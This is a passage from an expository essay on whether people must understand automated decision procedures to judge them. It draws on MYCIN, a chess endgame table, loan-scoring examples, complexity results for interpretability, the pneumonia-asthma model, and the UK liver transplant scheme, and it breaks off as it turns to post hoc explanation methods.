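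Moor's main example was MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that recommended drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections. Doctors often have to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and even experts disagree about some of the choices. The doctor entered the test results, the site of the infection, the patient's allergies and the state of the kidneys and liver, and MYCIN chose a treatment using more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw if certain conditions held. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and so could check its advice without knowing its overall record.

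In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. This figure measures agreement with people who don't always agree with one another. If experts accept about 80% of each other's recommendations, MYCIN was nearly as good as they were, but if they accept 98%, it was a good deal worse. MYCIN's rules were more informative than this figure because MYCIN used them to produce its advice, so a doctor who found a bad rule had found a fault in the advice.

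Moor used the same idea against Weizenbaum's claim that computers should never do the work of judges or psychiatrists. He thought a computer could conceivably justify its rulings with detailed precedents, or even a superb theory of justice, and that experts would then rate it as highly as themselves. He did not predict this. His reply supports step 1 much more than his argument about the bettor does. If a computer handed down sentences without reasons, people would, on Moor's account, have little to judge it by except its internal workings.

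So step 1 is false for betting and nearly true for sentencing. It is not quite true for sentencing because following someone's reasons requires less than full comprehensibility. The colleague who reads the professor's comments can tell whether the marking is sensible but may be unable to predict the next essay's grade.

### Both standards in one loan

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes three ways of automating decisions, and the standards for judging them differ. In one of them, an agency puts an existing rule for benefits into software. The right answer is whatever the rule gives, so anyone with the rule can check the software against it. Even this standard can be unclear. In one system for deciding who qualified for a state-funded caregiver, assessors recorded whether a person had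 any foot problems. One assessor entered that a person had none, because that person was an amputee. Software could process that entry without error, so anyone who calls the result wrong has to appeal to the rule's purpose.

A school may instead train a model to copy teachers' marks on essays. The school can measure how often the model agrees with the teachers, but there are no agreed right answers to check the teachers' marks against either. The remaining form of automation predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Repayment is about as clear a standard as social decisions offer, although nobody can observe whether applicants who were refused a loan would have repaid it.

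A lender that has predicted the chance of default must still decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a bank makes £1,000 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses £5,000 on each default. If the chance of default is *p*, the bank expects to gain (1 − *p*) × £1,000 and lose *p* × £5,000, so lending is profitable on average when *p* is below 1/6, or about 17%. Another bank with the same profits and losses also counts the benefit to borrowers who repay, which it values at £1,000 per loan, so its limit is 2/7, or about 29%. An applicant with a 20% chance of default will get a loan from the second bank but not the first, even if both use the same perfectly calibrated model. Repayment records could not show which limit is right.

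Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that lenders also have different goals. One may want to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to reach people whom other lenders overlook. A predatory lender could make the same prediction of default as a respectable one but use it to find people in underserved communities who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk warrants. Anyone can condemn that practice without looking at the model. Judging a procedure's purpose may therefore require very little understanding of how it works, provided the lender's use of it is public.

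Moor's one absolute limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. He thought this would leave computers plenty of other decisions. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that nobody can keep to this limit, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision making. The two banks illustrate the difficulty, since any program that uses predictions to refuse loans has to trade off bad loans against missed good ones at some rate, whether or not anyone wrote the rate down.

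Moor could answer that the bank chose the rate and the program merely applied it. In his own similar example, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of “Algorithmic bias”* reports that another philosopher, Gabbrielle Johnson, also finds the value judgements in developers' choices about the program's goal and what counts as a mistake. That answer works for a limit that somebody set, but less well for a model trained to copy loan officers, which may have picked up their unstated views about who deserves a chance. People would then have to find the values in the model before they could argue about them.

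### The chess table

Even when a decision has a clear standard, a supervisor may have to judge it before anyone knows how it will turn out. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, based their case for comprehensible machines largely on this problem. They start with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes in 1979. The presidential commission blamed the operators' confusion for turning an incident into a serious accident. They also describe a new automated steel mill near Amsterdam, where operators who didn't fully understand the control programs stood back until something was obviously going wrong. The mill ended up less productive than plants with traditional controls.

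The main example comes from chess. Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories used a computer to work backwards through the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. It found the best move in each of the roughly four million possible positions, and he stored the results in a table. The queen's side wins from nearly every starting position with best play, and masters expect to win with it against anybody. The program played the rook's side and always chose the move that delayed defeat the longest.

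At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to beat the program. Every position they faced was a winning one, but they failed even after many attempts. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this endgame, yet the program did so repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but neither Thompson nor the program could provide an explanation, because the only reason for each move was that it was in the table.

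Michie and Johnston then ask readers to imagine a table like this in control of a factory, a transport network or a defence system. One day it does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. The two people in charge ask each other, "Is this a system malfunction?", but have no way to tell. In a second example, air traffic control supervisors might see East Coast flights mysteriously re-routed to Dallas, or harmless planes grounded. Michie and Johnston conclude that people must be able to examine and refute a system's decisions.

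The table gives its supervisors too little information, while a program that calculates ahead, trying each possible move and each reply, gives them too much. A full printout of its work might cover a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston called the narrow band between these extremes the *human window*. Programs inside it store and calculate on a scale small enough for people to manage. By the book's estimates, people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and make about 18 mental discriminations a second.

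Michie and Johnston scorned the idea of adding a friendly display to a program outside the window, comparing it to handing out telescopes in Dover so that people can see the Eiffel Tower. They argued that designers have to build the program itself from concepts its users already have, as MYCIN's designers did. They accepted that this would reduce performance somewhat, but thought the loss acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. They made an exception for simpler tasks. A scheduling program, for example, can be opaque if it schedules a job better than the project manager could and does what the manager wants.

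Chess is an odd choice of example, though, because it supports Moor on how to judge a whole procedure. The table was correct that separating the king and rook was the best defence in those positions, while the masters had learned only a rule of thumb. A supervisor who trusted the rule of thumb and overrode the table would have lost sooner. People could also check that the table was reliable without understanding its strategy, by playing against it or having another computer recalculate it.

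Michie and Johnston's case is stronger for judging a single decision as it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air traffic system makes 10,000 decisions a day and ten of them are faults. All ten look strange to the supervisors, but so do 1% of the good decisions, or about 100, so only about one strange decision in eleven is a fault. Overriding every strange decision would undo about ten good ones for each fault caught, while never overriding would let every fault through. Supervisors can learn these odds from a long record, but not whether a particular strange decision, such as one about flights to Dallas, is a fault.

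To do better, they need a reason for this decision that they can check, such as a storm over New York. They could learn about the storm without understanding how the system schedules anything else. But even a good reason might not settle whether the decision was right, because air traffic control has no single goal like checkmate in chess. Sending flights to Dallas might slightly reduce the risk of a collision but strand thousands of passengers. Whether that is a fault depends partly on how much delay a small gain in safety is worth, a question with no clear answer.

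### Getting the grounds into the open

A storm is an easy reason to evaluate because everyone agrees that planes should avoid storms. Reasons for refusing someone a loan or a job are often more contentious. One of the purposes of explanation that Selbst and Barocas discuss is to expose the basis of a decision so that people can argue about whether it is a good one. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI has this purpose of helping interested parties assess whether an automated decision is justified.

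Selbst and Barocas add that describing how a model works doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. People usually judge that by intuition, and sometimes this works very well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on hospital records had associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because asthma patients tended to come to hospital earlier and got more immediate treatment. But anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that the model shouldn't treat it as a sign of lower risk. In another case, researchers discovered that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture, which people could see was a problem without needing a rule against using snow.

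Intuition helps much less with patterns that are merely strange. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, even a specialist might not have known how to interpret it. Kim discusses a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Installing a browser may be a sign of initiative, or the pattern may be a coincidence. Engineers tend to leave such patterns in a model unless the patterns look obviously wrong. Kim would make it illegal for an employer to rely on a pattern that nobody can explain if it also disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas regard both policies as default rules, which people adopt because intuition can no longer guide them.

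People can also accept an intuitive explanation too easily. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies appeared in the snow, and had to look it up. They admit that they would have found the story equally convincing the other way round.

Their remedy, close to the design history that Kroll wants, is to ask developers to document why they built the model as they did. This documentation would help answer questions such as why a lender predicts default rather than profit, but a hospital could not use it to determine whether skin cancer is a sound basis for predicting deaths from pneumonia. That would take medical research, which nobody would know to begin without first finding out that the model used skin cancer.

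### Robbins's catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explanations cannot serve the moral purpose people want them to serve. He imagines a loan model that explains each of its decisions. It refuses one applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It accepts another because he has little debt compared with his savings and a high income compared with his rent. A human checker would overturn the refusal and approve the acceptance, but Robbins says this is only because the checker already knows which considerations should count. If the bank knows that, a programmer can write those considerations into an ordinary program, and the bank does not need machine learning.

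Robbins argues that some decisions require an explanation whoever makes them, much as a parent demands one when a child hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing. Refusing a loan is such a decision, so he thinks banks should use hand-written rules for it rather than opaque models. A correct result is not enough, since an algorithm might accurately label someone a dangerous criminal but do so because of the person's race.

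Robbins would limit machine learning to tasks that people can judge by accuracy alone, such as flagging suspicious card payments or picking out moles for biopsy. Another of his examples is a program that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which is 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins says that it cannot cause harm, although he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program detects one. As he notes, the program for moles performs poorly on dark skin, which testers can discover from its results without any explanation of its decisions.

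The best reply to Robbins is that people can often recognise an unacceptable reason for a decision without being able to list all the acceptable ones. In their textbook chapter, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason, though few clubs will have thought to forbid it. Similarly, in the case of the short applicant, a bank that tried to list everything its program must ignore could easily forget height, but its staff would object as soon as they saw height in an explanation. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Michie and Johnston give the example of square roots, which are laborious to work out but easy to check by squaring.

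Robbins also assumes too quickly that anyone who knows which considerations should count can write the rule. A bank may know that debt and income are acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight to give them. Suppose it approves ten yes-or-no facts and wants a table that gives each a whole number of points from 0 to 5. There are 6<sup>10</sup> such tables, about 60 million, even before the bank chooses a passing score. If it uses repayment records to pick a good table, it is using machine learning, and its staff can still read the result. Robbins's catch therefore applies mainly to models that are not limited to approved considerations.

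Robbins considers a model that finds a good ground for a decision that nobody had thought of. If a diagnostic program relied on a particular eye colour, doctors could test whether eye colour was associated with the disease and, if it was, write it into a conventional program. He counts this as a benefit to knowledge, not a moral reason to demand explanations. But the doctors could run their test only because they had learned what the program was using. If it had been using race, they would have learned that in the same way, and the discovery would have mattered morally.

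People can't always recognize a bad ground for a decision. They need a ground that someone can name, and a model that combines several hundred facts may not have one. They may also have no shared idea of what counts as a good ground, as in Robbins's example of a program that explains every brushstroke of a modern painting. And they can be confidently wrong, as a chess master would have been in calling the separated king and rook a fault. So an explanation will expose some bad grounds, probably including many of the worst, but a model that passes inspection may still have others.

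Robbins later extended his argument in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), which holds that people should not delegate evaluations to machines at all. He argues that nobody can measure how effective a machine is at making evaluations, and that people judge one by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide. Language models will now write out considerations for almost any verdict, so the harder problem is finding out whether those considerations influenced the verdict.

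### Proposed minimum levels

Some people are already building programs to make moral decisions, whether or not machines should make them. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) try to set out how well people need to understand such programs. They define an artificial moral agent as a program that can make moral decisions with some autonomy, and their examples of such decisions include choosing treatments for patients and predicting whether criminals will reoffend.

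Vijayaraghavan and Badea roughly rank systems by how well people can understand them. The lowest level is a black box, which people can test but not read. Next are a black box with post hoc explanations and then a system whose learning process people understand formally. The highest level is a system that gives an intuitive, step-by-step account of each major decision. They think that guarantees about behaviour are enough for a program with a single purpose, but that a general-purpose program should also explain itself as it works or let people follow its steps on particular tasks. They also ask for more transparency as a program's reach grows. A program that picks out cheerful news for one person may need none, but with a mass audience it could help to create echo chambers.

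They think comparing a program's answers with a human's is not enough. A program could pass that test by memorising answers and still go wrong on a new case. A moral question may also have several acceptable answers, so a mismatch need not be a mistake. This is Moor's fuzzy standard again. They also say that the field is young and that they are proposing general rules on limited evidence.

The number of purposes a program serves seems a doubtful guide to how much explanation it needs. A lending program serves only one, so by that measure guarantees would be enough, although Vijayaraghavan and Badea also want intuitive explanations when several groups have a stake in the system, as borrowers and banks do. A guarantee is useful only if people can agree on what should be guaranteed. In the COMPAS dispute, the two sides disagreed about what fairness meant, and Northpointe could not have satisfied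 both definitions at once.

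## Reading the procedure itself

A bank can find out what its lending program counts against people by reading the program, provided a person can understand it. Suppose the bank uses this table (the numbers are invented) and lends to anyone who scores at least 6 points.

| Fact | Weakest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | under £20,000: 0 | £20,000 to £40,000: 3 | over £40,000: 2 |
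| Missed payments in two years | two or more: 0 | one: 2 | none: 4 |
| Time in current job | under one year: 0 | one to five years: 1 | over five years: 2 |

Three facts with three levels each make 27 kinds of applicant, which anyone can score by hand in a few minutes. The table approves ten kinds and refuses seventeen. It never approves anyone with two or more missed payments, because the other two facts add up to at most 5 points. So the bank automatically refuses these applicants under a rule that nobody wrote down and that the bank may or may not want.

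A reader will also notice that people who earn over £40,000 get one point less than people who earn £30,000. The lost point changes the decision in only one of the nine combinations of payment history and time in a job. An applicant with one missed payment and three years in the same job scores 6 on £30,000 and gets the loan, but on £50,000 she scores 5 and doesn't.

Someone who judged the table by its results would probably miss this. If one applicant in 200 is of the unlucky kind, 3,000 cases will include about fifteen of them. The bank refuses them all, so none will ever appear in its decision record as a mistake. A reader finds the oddity by comparing two numbers in one row. It may not be a fault, since high earners might come to this bank only after other banks have turned them down, but the reader now knows what to ask.

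Tables like this stay readable as they grow, up to a point. Twenty facts with three levels each make about 3.5 billion kinds of applicant, but the table still has only sixty numbers. Because the points add up, a reader can spot the odd income points by looking along one row. To check whether a single fact rules an applicant out, the reader adds up the best scores in all the other rows.

Now suppose the bank gives the same twenty facts to a neural network with two layers of a hundred units each. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't. The network has about 16,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the bank can print them all. But moving to a higher income band can change the totals in every unit of the first layer. How that affects the score depends on which units were above zero,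 and therefore on the other nineteen facts. A person could study the whole printout and still not know whether a higher income ever lowers the score.

### How hard the questions are

A computer could search the network for such a case, but the search might take too long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to answer several questions about three kinds of model. Each model takes yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no.

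One of their questions is what smallest change would reverse a decision. For the applicant on £50,000, any one of three changes would do so: no missed payments, a longer time in the job or, absurdly, a lower income. They also ask for the smallest set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are. Having two missed payments is enough to settle it. Another question is how many of the possible applicants who share certain facts would be approved. Of the nine kinds of applicant with one missed payment, three get the loan.

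In computer science, a problem is tractable if some method always solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Increasing the number of facts from thirty to sixty makes the method take four times as long if its time grows with the square of the number of facts, but about a billion times as long if its time doubles with every added fact.

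A problem is *NP-complete* if anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, and a fast method for finding answers would also solve thousands of other hard problems. Barceló and colleagues make the standard assumption that no such method exists, so they treat NP-complete problems as intractable. The other labels in the table below are for problems at least as hard.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
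|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle it? | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| How many applicants with these facts get a yes? | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is a flowchart in which no path repeats a question, and decision trees are the simplest kind. A linear model compares a weighted sum with a threshold, like the points table.

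A computer can find the smallest change that alters a linear model's decision by ranking the facts according to how much each contributes to that decision and reversing the largest contributors first. If reversing the top three does not change the decision, no other three will. This shortcut fails for neural networks because two changes that have no effect separately may reverse the decision together. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change for a neural network is hard by building networks that encode an NP-complete puzzle, so that any method that always found the smallest change quickly could also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

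Simple models do not have an advantage on every question. Finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is easy for a linear model but NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. Counting is easy for decision trees, but for linear models it falls into the same complexity class as for neural networks.

A points table avoids the difficulty with counting because its points are small whole numbers. If twenty yes-or-no facts are worth up to 5 points each, the totals can only run from 0 to 100. A computer can go through the facts one at a time and keep track of how many combinations reach each total. That takes about 2,000 small steps, while scoring every combination would take about a million. Even when the weights are not small whole numbers, a computer can quickly estimate the count closely for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues show that this is not possible in general for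 a neural network.

All these results describe the worst case, and a bank's network may be much easier to analyse than the worst network of its size. Finding an answer is also easier when it involves only a few changes. With sixty yes-or-no facts, there are about six million ways to change up to five of them, and a computer that tries a million a second needs six seconds. An applicant could hardly use advice to change more than five things about herself, so the question she cares about most may be easy to answer even for a network that nobody understands.

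The bank's question about income is harder, because the bank has to show that a higher income wouldn't lower the score of any possible applicant. Searching for a counterexample and not finding one doesn't show this.

A computer can also quickly answer questions about a model that people can't understand. The theory measures time relative to the size of the model, so it classes most questions about a decision tree with a million branches as easy, although nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they accept that the ranking depends on the questions one picks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that combine many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to models that add up separate effects.

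### Rudin's case and the cost in accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build inherently interpretable models when a lot depends on the decision. She thinks building black boxes and then trying to explain them will perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her later proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without first proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, a requirement that black boxes would rarely if ever meet.

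How much accuracy that rule sacrifices depends on how often a readable model can match the best unreadable one. It probably often can, because many quite different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Suppose the bank with about 60 million possible points tables for its ten approved facts tests them on 3,000 past borrowers, and the best table is right about 90% of the time. Chance could easily move that figure by a percentage point in either direction, so the bank has little reason to prefer the best table to one that is half a point behind. If one table in 10,000 comes that close, the bank has about 6,000 to choose from and can look for one in which no fact counts the wrong way.

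This makes a good readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. The argument is strongest where the available facts leave much of the outcome unexplained. For example, whether people repay a loan depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that no application form can record, so all the models are limited to about the same accuracy. The two-fact formula that did nearly as well as COMPAS fits this pattern.

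The Rashomon effect also means that a bank's choice between two equally good models can decide whether some applicants get a loan. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree about as many as 20% of applicants. Those applicants could read every line of the chosen model without learning that the other model would have decided differently.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used hospital records to measure how much accuracy they lost by using a readable model. They used a *generalised additive model*, which works like a points table except that the points for a fact such as age can follow a curve. The model could also assign points to some pairs of facts, and a reader can inspect the points for each pair on a coloured map.

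A model's *AUC* for pneumonia is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the readable model scored 0.858, while two opaque methods scored 0.846 and 0.849. On a much larger set of records, used to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the best opaque one both scored about 0.783.

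So for records like these, readable models performed almost as well as the others. But the comparison is more than ten years old and didn't include any modern neural networks, so newer methods may have a larger advantage over readable ones.

Models that people can understand are sometimes less accurate. In the mid-1990s, before these additive models were available, a neural network scored 0.86 on another set of pneumonia patients and a standard linear method scored 0.77. Given 100 pairs of patients, each with one who died and one who survived, the network would put about 14 pairs in the wrong order and the linear model about 23. Simplifying a model further can also reduce its accuracy. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the curves in their model with bands that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, the score fell by about 0.01.

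The drawback of requiring a readable procedure is greatest when the raw data are pixels or sounds. Awarding points for a single pixel makes no sense, because its meaning depends on the pixels around it. Nobody could write a points table that detects signs of cardiac arrest in the sound of an emergency call.

A model can also be readable in principle but too long to read. The model for hospital readmissions has 4,456 terms. Inspecting them at a minute each would take more than 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead listed the terms that mattered most for individual patients. One patient's predicted risk was 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can learn a good deal about the patient from such a list, but much less about the rest of the model.

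### What readers catch

Researchers first noticed the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of dying from pneumonia in the mid-1990s, when a program that learned readable rules produced a rule containing it. They were trying to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home, but the asthma patients in the records had done well because they usually went straight to intensive care.

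Someone had to read the rule to find this problem, because no test on past patients would have exposed it. Those patients had received the same intensive care, so the rule predicted their outcomes correctly, and a model without it might well have scored worse.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules and had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They decided against the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The researchers chose the linear model instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

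About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. The original researchers hadn't noticed either, even though they had used readable models. The heart rate graph also showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had treated every rate in that range as normal and entered it as zero.

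These readers were experts who went through the model term by term, looking for problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when ordinary people use a readable model to make decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online used a linear model to help estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

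Some participants could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour should have come from what they saw of the model.

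People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were clearly better at guessing its predictions, so by that measure the model was more comprehensible to them. But they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-fact model as a black box followed theirs, although following the two-fact model exactly would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overestimated its price because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

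In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate of every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it came back for people who received no warning, but not for those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. In the first two experiments, among participants who had a model, those who could see all eight weights gave the least accurate estimates of ordinary prices, even though they had the most information.

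The participants were not estate agents and worked with one kind of model on one kind of task, so the results may not carry over to an experienced loan officer. But the results do show that being able to predict a model's output is different from being able to tell when the output is wrong.

The researchers designed the odd apartments after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with a black box. So the same weights helped people examining the whole rule but hindered people judging one case at a time. A bank that wants to benefit from a readable model should probably have someone study it before using it, rather than rely on staff to notice its mistakes as they process applications.

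Readers can also lose confidence in a rule for poor reasons. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a program that rates how positive a piece of writing is by adding up weights for individual words. One version coloured each word by how the program had interpreted it. This helped users who had no idea how the program worked, but users who already had a theory tended to fixate on the words it had got wrong and trust it less. The study measured how accurate people thought the program was, not whether they could catch its errors. But almost any long sum contains some weights that look wrong, and a reader who finds one may reject a model that is right overall.

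### The liver score

The British scheme for allocating donor livers disadvantaged some patients for years, even though its statistical models were readable. Until 2018, hospitals mostly received livers from their own region and gave priority to the patients in greatest need. Then NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, switched to national matching. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the aim as giving each liver to the patient most likely to benefit.

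Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two models behind the score. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long the patient would survive after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions, calculated from seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient.

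In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why the algorithm disadvantaged younger patients. The models counted only the first five years, and with a transplant, nearly every group of patients could expect to live for about 4.5 of them. If, without a transplant, a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of the five years and a 65-year-old for two, the score is one extra year for the younger patient and 2.5 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver. Over a whole lifetime, the transplant might have given the younger patient 30 more years and the older one 10.

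People could see this without studying the weights, and a patient group pointed it out through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because they had no readily available data for a longer period. Narayanan and colleagues note that public information about the scheme emphasized the list of inputs, although the target variable is often more important for fairness.

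The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out by accident that the score existed. NHS staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She used an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built to work out how the score treated people like her. She didn't need to follow the statistics, because she could enter her own details and see the result.

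Sources disagree about how badly younger patients fared. A 2024 study in The Lancet found a severe bias against them, and according to NHS figures in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, they waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. A liver specialist went too far in telling the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the one it replaced.

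Patients with liver cancer had a different problem, much harder to see in the formula. For the first three years they rarely received livers through the score. They also left the waiting list because of death or deterioration 1.58 times as often as patients with chronic liver disease alone. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found the cause by experiment in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They added cancer to simulated patients, changed nothing else, and recalculated the score. The chance of an offer went down, because the model predicted that cancer would help people survive without a transplant.

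Anyone can read the weights in a model of this type, but the scheme had one set for patients with cancer and another for patients without, and each set measured patients against a different baseline. NHS Blood and Transplant records that the baseline patient had a bilirubin level of 62 in the set for patients without cancer and 22 in the set for patients with it. Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver is failing, so the baseline cancer patient had a much healthier liver by that measure. A doctor could have found every weight in both sets sensible and still missed the absurd result, which appeared only when the same person moved from one set to the other.

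This was black-box testing, guided by a suspicion from the decision record. It required access to the score but hardly any understanding of how the score worked, which is evidence against step 1. But explaining the result and deciding what to change required looking at how the developers had built the models.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, which Narayanan and colleagues say corrected the bias against cancer patients, but it kept the five-year limit. People had understood the fault in that limit from the beginning, so making the formula easier to read would not have been enough to remove it, and someone with the power to change the scheme also had to act on the warning.

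A formal review of the scheme followed. In April 2025, seven years after the scheme began, a group of charities was still asking, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), for independent experts to check the calculation and for the NHS to share it openly. The review's draft recommended a simpler design, a tool for calculating scores, an appeals process and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. PSC Support backed all of these in its response that September, *NLOS*, but complained that adjustments the scheme's own advisers had agreed on had still not been made after more than five years. The review committee has since finished its work, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, and those now in charge of carrying out its recommendations include Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who traced the cancer fault.

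## Explanations produced after the decision

A bank that doesn't want to replace its neural network with a points table can keep the network and use a separate method to explain each decision afterwards. Computer scientists call this a *post hoc explanation*. If such explanations were enough for people to judge the decisions, nobody would have to understand the network itself, and step 1 would be in doubt.

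### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the network gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 83. A woman who earns £28,000 and owes £6,000 on her credit cards asks to borrow £10,000. She scores 78, and the bank refuses her. Three widely used methods can explain the refusal by rerunning the network on altered versions of her application, so nobody needs to look inside the network.

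*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, finds a simple formula that imitates the network for applicants who resemble her:

1. The software invents a few thousand applicants whose facts differ slightly from hers.
2. It runs the network on each of them and records the scores.
3. It finds the weighted sum of the facts that best matches those scores.
4. It reports the weights.

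For this applicant, it might report that every extra £1,000 of card debt lowers her score by about 4 points, every extra £1,000 she asks for lowers it by about 2.5, and every extra £1,000 of income raises it by about 0.8.

*Shapley values* are named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them for dividing the gains from joint work. Here they divide the difference between her score and a reference applicant's. Suppose the reference applicant earns the same as she does but owes £4,000, asks for £8,000 and scores 88. The software replaces the reference applicant's facts with hers one at a time. If it changes the debt first, the score drops from 88 to 83, and changing the loan then takes it to 78. If it changes the loan first, the score drops to 86, and changing the debt then takes it to 78. Changing the debt lowers the score by 5 points in one order and 8 in the other, so the debt's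 Shapley value is the average, 6.5. The loan's is 3.5, and together they add up to the full 10-point difference. Twenty facts have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, so for a complicated model the software usually tries only a sample.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the facts that would have reversed the decision. To compare a change in income with a change in debt, the software divides each by the typical spread of that fact among applicants, here £12,000 for income and £5,000 for both debt and loan size. It then searches for altered applications that the network would approve and reports the closest. Each of these changes would bring the applicant up to 83:

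| Change | Distance if the changes are added up | Distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £34,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loan falls to £8,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Card debt falls to £4,750 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Card debt falls to £5,000 and loan to £9,400 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

If the software measures distance by adding up the changes, the closest alternative is to owe £1,250 less. If it measures in a straight line, as on a map, the closest is to owe £1,000 less and borrow £600 less. Two banks with the same network could therefore give her different explanations, both of them true. The software may also miss the closest change, since most methods search by rules of thumb and stop at one that is fairly close.

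### Faithful and clear, but no help

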